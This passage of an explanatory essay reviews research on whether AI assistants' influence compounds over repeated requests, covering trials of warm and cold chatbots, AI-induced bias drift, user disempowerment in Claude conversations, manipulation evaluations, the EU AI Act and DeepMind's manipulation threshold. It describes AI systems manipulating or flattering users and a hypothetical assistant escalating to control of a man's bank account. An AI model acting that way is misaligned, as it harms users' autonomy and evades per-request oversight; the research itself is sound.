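No group received the request without the week of messages, which is a bigger problem for judging whether influence compounds. The AI partner might have persuaded 46 percent of people to install a productivity app on the first day, in which case the other six days of conversation added nothing. The partners' plans also aimed to build trust through conversation, not to get people to agree to larger and larger favours, so even a clear effect of the week would have come from the relationship rather than from escalation.

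The other measures do suggest that the relationship mattered. Volunteers reported more emotional trust in the AI partner than in the human one, and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One called it "a very good listener". But people who liked the AI partner would have written to it more, so the number of messages may be a result of trust rather than a cause of it.

Dropout could also have affected the results. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 withdrew, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to it. If those who left had less patience for daily conversation with strangers, the 22 who stayed were probably more open than most people to a friendly request.

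Insiders told the researchers that in real scams, junior workers handle the weeks of friendly conversation and a senior specialist takes over to get the money. In Burger and Petty's low-ball experiment, students stopped complying when a different researcher made the second request, but they could see the change, which someone receiving text messages may not notice.

### What grows and what fades over weeks

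Kirk and colleagues followed a far larger group for longer. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults had a 5-to-10-minute conversation with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

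The effects did not all change in the same way. The table shows differences between randomly assigned groups, in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| Difference between groups | At the start | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging people found the warm versions than the cold ones | 11 | 4 |
| How much more people relied on the model if their conversations were personal | 7.2 | 10.1 |
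| How much more comfortable they felt disclosing things if their conversations were personal | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The advantage of warmth faded as people came to like the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more. This resembles findings on repeated exposure and rewards, in which a pleasant thing loses some of its effect when people get it every day. The warm versions also made people see the model more as a friend and less as a tool, but that view formed within the first week and then stayed the same.

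Reliance is the outcome closest to agreement, because it includes acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The difference in reliance between people who had personal conversations and those who discussed politics grew by nearly 3 points over the month. This could be because the first group came to rely on the model more or because the second came to rely on it less. Still, something about personal conversations had a stronger effect in the fourth week than in the first, even as people found them less appealing.

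People also said they felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. Most of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the model. If attachment had built up a little with every conversation, the sadness should have risen more steadily.

For some participants, the model could draw on their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed that it could, but this had little or no effect on most outcomes. Memory might matter more if an assistant used it to remind people of things they had agreed to, which the researchers did not test.

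Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation at the start of the month. Together, the two trials provide one of the few comparisons between one exposure to an influence and about twenty. After four weeks of conversations, people who had talked to the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to the cold ones. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

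Compounding would produce this result, but so would an effect that disappears within a few days of each conversation and leaves nothing for the next one to build on. People in the first trial answered the question just after their last conversation, when such an effect would still be present. People in the second had not talked to the model for a month, so it would have disappeared. A third group, whose only conversation came at the end of the month, would distinguish between the two explanations.

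The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two trials, as they acknowledge, and this weakens another of their comparisons. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time. After the month of conversations, 44 percent did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28 percent in the single-conversation trial. But the people who volunteered for a month of daily conversations may have been more sociable, or more interested in AI, from the start.

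*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of similar length, found less. It covers 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, and is the four-week study that Li and colleagues use as an example. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these changes had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but either could have caused the other, or a third factor could have caused both.

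The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the model acted to build a relationship, a more direct way to influence attachment than changing its voice or the topic. Their trial also had twice as many participants, and most of the effects it found were small enough for a smaller trial to miss.

### Judgements that drift towards the machine's

People can also change without anyone asking them for anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people a set of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers first trained an AI system on answers from 50 people, who called 53 percent of the sets sad. The system exaggerated their bias and called about 65 percent of new sets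 sad.

A new group of people then judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the system's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs about a third of the time. The researchers were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the system's.

| Stage | Sets that people called sad in their first answers |
|---|---|
| Before working with the AI system | 49.9% |
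| First block of trials with the system | 50.7% |
| Last block of trials with the system | 61.4% |

This is the clearest case of growth among the AI studies, because the same people's judgements shifted further the longer they worked with the system. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such growth, but those humans were less biased than the AI system, so there was less bias to learn.

But this growth has a limit. The system called about 65 percent of the sets sad, and by the last block people had moved three quarters of the way from their starting point to that figure. They were learning from a system with a fixed bias, so their errors should level off at around the size of the system's, even if they learned to imitate it perfectly.

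For the bias to keep growing, the system would have to become more biased too. This could happen if its developers retrained it on the answers of people it had already influenced, then used the new version with more people. Glickman and Sharot call this a snowball effect. In this experiment, influence passed only once from people to the system and once from the system to other people, so it did not show what further rounds would add.

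When the researchers told people that the AI system's answers came from another person, the bias still grew, but by less. People may reasonably have thought that a trained system would be better than a human at averaging 12 faces. The human-like avatar in Second Life had a different advantage. An assistant that is friendly enough to seem like a person and accurate enough to seem better than one could have both advantages, but neither experiment tested this.

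The man who lets an assistant manage his money could be affected in this way even if it never asked for a new permission. If it classified slightly too many payments as routine, and he saw its classifications every day, he might start classifying payments the same way. Later, he might see letting it pay bills on its own as an obvious step. His idea of what needed checking would have changed, though he would be no more compliant than before.

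### When the user does the asking

In actual use, people often make requests of the AI instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. Software grouped and summarised the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages without permission. Among other patterns, the researchers looked for users handing over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values.

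Some users repeatedly asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner. In conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and when to send each message. They appeared to use its messages almost unchanged, then came back for the next one. Others treated the assistant as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some people who sent messages the assistant had written later regretted it, saying the words had not really been theirs.

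A series like this avoids much of the drop-out that weakens a long series of requests, because the user does the asking and has nothing to refuse. She leaves only if she stops wanting help, and the study offers some evidence that users like these conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the researchers' term for this kind of harm, received more approving ratings than average. A review article, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, describes a related finding by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that flattering replies increase users' trust in AI systems and dependence on them.

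Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But a rate per conversation doesn't show how often the same person is affected. The same rate could come from one user in a thousand having this kind of conversation every time, or from every user having one in a thousand. The effects would have plenty of opportunity to build up for the few users in the first case, but for hardly anyone in the second.

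Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound because a person who acts on values that aren't her own ends up in situations that reflect those values, and may drift further and further from the life she wants. However, privacy restrictions limited them to studying single conversations, so their claim about compounding is an argument and not one of their results.

It also concerns consequences more than willingness. Someone who lets an assistant write all her messages to a new partner may end up with a partner who has read almost nothing she wrote herself. This could happen even if she were no more willing to ask for another message after the twentieth than after the first. The damage would accumulate as it does in Funder and Ozer's example of the exhausted wife.

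The researchers did find that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in conversations that users had sent in as feedback. But different people may have sent feedback at the beginning and end of that period. New users may have brought different problems, newer models may have behaved differently, or people in general may have come to trust AI systems more. None of these would mean that individual users had moved further step by step.

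### A trial with rising requests

None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear either a rising series of requests from a language model or only the last one.

| Study | What the researchers repeated or followed | Did requests rise? | Was there a direct-request control? | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | A week of messages, then one request | No | No | Agreement measured once |
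| Kirk and colleagues | Weekday conversations for four weeks | No | No | Appeal faded, the difference in reliance grew, and seeing the model as a friend levelled off |
| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* | Chatbot use for four weeks | No | No | No significant effect of the assigned conditions |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 judgements, each followed by the AI system's answer | No | No, but a baseline and a group with human partners | Bias grew until the last block |
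| Sharma and colleagues | Exchanges within single conversations | Not measured, since users did much of the asking | No | Individuals not followed |

Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that an experiment with increasingly large requests would be practical. They recruited six groups of more than 300 people, and 89 percent completed the month. With the same schedule, researchers could have the model ask people in one group for access to one day of their calendar, then a week, then a month, and finally for permission to accept invitations on their behalf. Another group would have the same number of conversations but receive only the final request.

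Using an AI requester also avoids some of the problems psychologists have had with human requesters. Software doesn't get tired, and it doesn't learn which group a person is in unless somebody programs it to. It can also record every refusal, delay and objection, which would show whether later steps get easier.

The researchers would have to write the model's requests in advance. If the model could choose its own words, it might explain its later requests better to people it had already persuaded, and the groups would then differ in the quality of the requests they received as well as in their history. However, scripting the requests would make the model a less realistic assistant.

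The trial would also need to control for how useful the help is, since the man with the bank account may be agreeing because of his assistant's good record. The model could do the same useful work equally well in every group, except for a few harmless mistakes with half the people in each group. If people agree because of the model's record, the mistakes should lower agreement about equally whether or not people heard the smaller requests. If their own earlier agreements matter too, people who heard the rising series should still agree more often than those who heard only the final request, even after seeing the mistakes.

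## Can an AI system's influence be judged one request at a time?

A reviewer who looked separately at each suggestion in the bank-account example would have approved them all. The argument against judging influence this way has two premises:

1. Each request in a series passes a test that looks at that request alone.
2. A person's earlier agreements change how she responds to later requests.

It follows that the series can affect her in a way that none of the tests detects.

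The argument shows only that such an effect is possible. The size of the effect depends on the second premise, and the evidence for that premise comes mostly from pairs of requests, where the average effect is modest. Agreeing to one request can also make people more likely to refuse the next, as it did in Chartrand's experiment when the same person immediately asked for more. A test on people who have never used the assistant could therefore either underestimate or overestimate a request's influence on regular users.

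### Ten price rises

Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month and proposes a 10 percent price rise every year. A reviewer approves any rise of up to 10 percent if the customer hears about it in advance and can cancel. After ten approved rises, the customer pays $10 × 1.1¹⁰ = $25.94 a month, about 2.6 times the first price.

The reviewer misses the total increase because his rule compares each price only with the one before. He would miss it even if the customer's earlier agreements had no effect on her, so this failure doesn't depend on the second premise. He can easily fix it by adding a rule that the price may not exceed twice the original. He would then reject the eighth rise, to $21.44.

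The total doesn't show that the series influenced the customer. If she would have paid $30 at the start, every price was acceptable to her all along. But suppose she would have refused anything above $15. The fifth rise, to $16.11, is the first to exceed that limit, so if she accepts it, her limit has risen. The small steps may have raised it, but so may improvements in the assistant or increases in other prices. With general inflation of 3 percent a year, a limit of $15 would become $17.39 after five years, and the price would not exceed the rising limit until the seventh rise.

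The man's bank account is a harder case because permissions, unlike prices, don't add up to a total. The reviewer could look at the access the assistant would have if the man agreed to the request, and ask whether an assistant should be able to move a customer's money without asking first. But only some customers will ever want this, so to judge the request the reviewer has to know what this man would have chosen without the earlier suggestions.

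### A check that uses the person's history

One objection is that a reviewer can still judge one request at a time if he can see the person's history. He asks whether a rise to $16.11 is acceptable for someone who started at $10, rather than whether the rise is small. An assistant could keep a record of every request and answer, which few door-to-door fundraisers could do.

This would solve the arithmetic problem, but the reviewer most needs to know how much the customer would have agreed to pay at the start, and a list of past agreements doesn't show that. She paid $10, then $11, then $12.10, but would at first have refused to pay more than $15. Another customer with the same record might have been willing to pay $30. Asking her after the fifth rise is too late, because the earlier rises may already have changed her answer.

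The company could ask her at the start and save the reply. But what people say they want can differ a lot from what they agree to. As Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) note in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, most people say they would prefer to refuse if a researcher asked them to unlock their phone and hand it over. In the paper's two main experiments, at least 70 percent of every group handed over their phone. A saved preference would therefore poorly predict what the customer will do, but it could help identify agreements she didn't want to make.

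People also change their minds for good reasons, so when a request goes beyond a limit someone set earlier, the assistant should ask about it instead of automatically refusing. It might say, "In January you didn't want me to move money without asking. Is that still true?" Someone who values consistency may then withhold permission so that her answer matches what she said in January, even if she now has good reason to trust the assistant.

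If nobody recorded people's preferences at the start, a comparison group can partly make up for the missing record. Suppose 22 out of 100 people accept the final request when asked directly, and 43 out of 100 accept it after the series. At least 21 people in the second group agreed because of the series. The comparison would be enough to judge how the company designed the assistant, but not to tell whether a particular customer would have agreed anyway.

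### Teaching and therapy also use small steps

Another objection is that small steps often help people. A therapist treating a fear of spiders may first ask the patient to look at a drawing, then a photograph, then a spider in a jar, and finally to hold a spider, which the patient would have refused to do at the first session. If a reviewer rejected every series of requests that ended with something the person would have refused at the start, they would reject this treatment too.

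The patient, however, knows from the start that she may end up holding a spider. She wants to reach that point, even though she can't face it yet. She can also stop at any session without having to persuade the therapist.

It matters whether people know the goal of a series of requests, endorse it at the outset and can easily stop. A series can meet one of these conditions but not another, so each has to be considered. Milgram's participants could see from the start how strong the shocks would get, but stopping meant defying the experimenter. A car buyer wants the car and can leave the showroom, but the salesman hides the real price until the buyer has agreed to buy.

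Endorsement has to come early because a successful series of requests can also change what people approve of. The man may be glad in the fifth month that his assistant moves his money, but we can't tell from his approval whether the small steps led him to approve. Regret is more informative because it means that someone doesn't endorse the result even after going through the whole series.

Teaching doesn't always meet these conditions. A philosophy student can't endorse a conclusion before she hears it, though she can choose to study the arguments and remain free to reject them. A young child can't judge whether she will be glad to have learned to read, so parents and teachers decide for her. An assistant that applied this exception to adults would be treating them like children.

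The man first agreed to let his assistant help with his household spending. Nobody told him that it might eventually control his accounts, and perhaps nobody had planned that. Each new suggestion may have followed from what he had already allowed. Even if a company has no such plan to disclose, it could show him every permission the assistant might request and let him rule some out in advance.

### Testing a whole series

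A company could test the price rises by randomly dividing its new customers into two groups. One group would get ten yearly rises, while the other would pay $10 for ten years and then get a single rise to $25.94. Anyone who cancelled before the end would count as having refused the final price.

Testing a series of requests may take fewer people than testing one step. In the earlier model, a single acceptance raised agreement to the target request from 22 to 26 percent, and a study would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If four fifths of the effect carried over from each step to the next, twenty steps would raise agreement to 43 percent, and about 75 people in each group would be enough, not counting replacements for dropouts. A single-step study with a few hundred people could easily fail to detect an effect even if the series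 had a large one.

Google DeepMind has published materials that researchers could adapt for this purpose. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies the lab ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI, a model instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, along with behaviour such as choices in a simulated investment task.

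The researchers also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. This would be a poor way to detect an escalating series, because each suggestion could be honest and useful and contain no such tactic. Measuring people before the first request and again after the whole series would work better. The topic would also matter, because King reports that success at manipulating people in one area did not predict success in another, and that the models were least effective on health. A series that had little effect on which supplements people chose might still affect how they managed their money.

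Researchers could tell another group at the start where the series of requests might lead. The low-ball experiments suggest that stating the final terms early can affect whether people agree, at least when the terms become more demanding only once.

But a large request at the start can also make people more likely to accept smaller ones, as in the door-in-the-face technique. If the assistant asked the man on the first day to let it move his money, he might refuse and then feel he should at least share his statements. It would be better to describe the last step without asking him to accept it. The researchers should also check whether people who heard this description accepted the early requests more often than people who didn't.

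### Giving people the words to refuse

Some people agree because they can't think of a polite way to say no. To test whether giving people the words would help, Schlund and colleagues had an experimenter ask students to unlock their phones and let her take them out of the room. She told everyone that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. She also told one group, "If you'd like to refuse, you may do so," and told the other that they could refuse by saying, "I'd rather not."

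The researchers then made the difference between the scripts clearer, tried the new versions in a pilot study, and used them in a larger experiment.

| Experiment | People | Felt free to refuse (1–7): told they could | Felt free to refuse (1–7): given the words | Handed over phone: told they could | Handed over phone: given the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 174 | 4.25 | 4.71 | 80% | 70% |
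| Pilot | 38 | 3.88 | 4.89 | 95% | 58% |
| Second | 323 | 4.51 | 4.83 | 83% | 78% |

People felt significantly freer in all three studies when they were given words for refusing. Fewer handed over their phones, but the difference was significant only in the pilot. The two main experiments together give an odds ratio for refusing of 1.54, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.37. If 80 percent of people would comply after only hearing that they could refuse, this implies that about 72 percent would comply when given the words. The interval for that estimate runs from about 63 percent to just over 80 percent, so the wording might have no effect on compliance or quite a useful one.

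Including the pilot would make the effect on compliance significant. Schlund and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because such a small study can give misleading results, and they could not explain why its effect was so much larger than that of the second experiment, which used the same scripts.

The ratings of freedom also came after people had decided, so they may partly reflect the decision. Someone who has just refused without any trouble knows she could, while someone who has handed over her phone has to imagine refusing.

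For an AI assistant, the benefit may be smaller. The students faced a person holding out a basket for their phones, whereas a user can often press a button marked "No". In a long series of requests, it may matter more that the assistant doesn't repeat a request the user has refused. In the drop-out model, asking repeatedly until people agreed greatly increased the number who completed a series.

A company may need to do more than remind users that they are free to refuse. Schlund and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such reminders tended to increase compliance. Under self-perception theory, the reminders could also make one agreement more likely to lead to the next, because a user who feels that she agreed freely may conclude that she trusts the assistant. But the 39-laboratory study found that reminders of free choice had no detectable effect on attitudes, so this risk may be small.

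### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to influence people in harmful ways. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its guidance.

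The EU AI Act recognises harm that builds up. *Recital 29*, the part of its preamble that explains the ban, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The phrase follows a passage on exploiting vulnerable people, but the Commission applies the same idea to manipulation in general. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include "the cumulative effects of multiple actions" among the factors that determine how severe a harm is. Short-lived effects can also become significant if they occur often.

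It is less clear whether small *influences* count when they add up. In its guidelines, the European Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour "rather than a minor influence", but does not specify whether this applies to one request or a whole series. The ban applies to AI systems, not individual requests, so a regulator could reasonably consider everything a system did to a person. But the Commission also calls for the prohibitions to be interpreted narrowly because violations carry the highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

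A regulator would also have to identify a manipulative technique. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation, which is usually covert, from lawful persuasion, which is open and relies on accurate information. Ten honest and useful suggestions might all count as lawful persuasion unless their order was itself manipulative. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, since the ban can cover techniques that a system learns in training, which could include asking for something small first. But manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if it is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions.

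The clearest example of escalation in the guidelines is an AI toy that offers children rewards for "increasingly risky challenges", such as climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. It falls under a separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. But a reviewer could object to this toy without seeing the whole series, because encouraging a child to handle sharp objects is dangerous even as a first request.

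Having to prove significant harm would exclude many other cases. After ten rises, the customer in the price example pays about $190 a year more than at first, which probably isn't significant harm for most people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. European consumer law has no harm threshold of this kind, so it might be easier to use against a company that misled customers about future prices.

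Even with serious harm, a regulator would need evidence that the system caused the decision. In an experiment, a control group that receives only the direct request shows what people would "otherwise" have done. The European Commission does not require proof that the effect has already happened, but it does require a plausible causal link, based partly on existing scientific knowledge. Researchers have little such knowledge about long series of small requests.

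The European Commission judges teaching and therapy partly by the conditions that separate the spider treatment from manipulation. A system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it works openly and users freely choose it. Medical treatment is also exempt when it follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent where required. But the Commission also places a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking outside the ban, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Good results are enough in that example, even though the Commission doesn't mention whether users agreed to the techniques.

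*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published before the law was final, warned about the exemption for therapy because digital treatments were poorly regulated. It also proposed that the Act protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since each influences the other. That protection would matter if a series of requests changed what someone wanted before it changed what she did. The final ban still refers to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines also mention how people form opinions and beliefs.

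The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the package added prohibitions to Article 5. These concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so they do not settle how to judge a series of small influences.

### A company's threshold for manipulation

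In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". The change must also be reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

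The threshold's wording uses the plural "interactions", which allows for influence that builds up over many conversations, so evaluators could apply it as written to a whole series. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a documented argument for the model's safety, before releasing it to the public.

But the threshold is exploratory, and Google DeepMind says it may change substantially as research develops. It is in the framework's section on misuse, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. The threshold might cover a criminal group that used a model to win the trust of thousands of victims over several weeks. It probably would not cover an ordinary assistant that gradually gained control of one man's bank account, since this could happen without anyone meaning him harm and the damage would be far too small.
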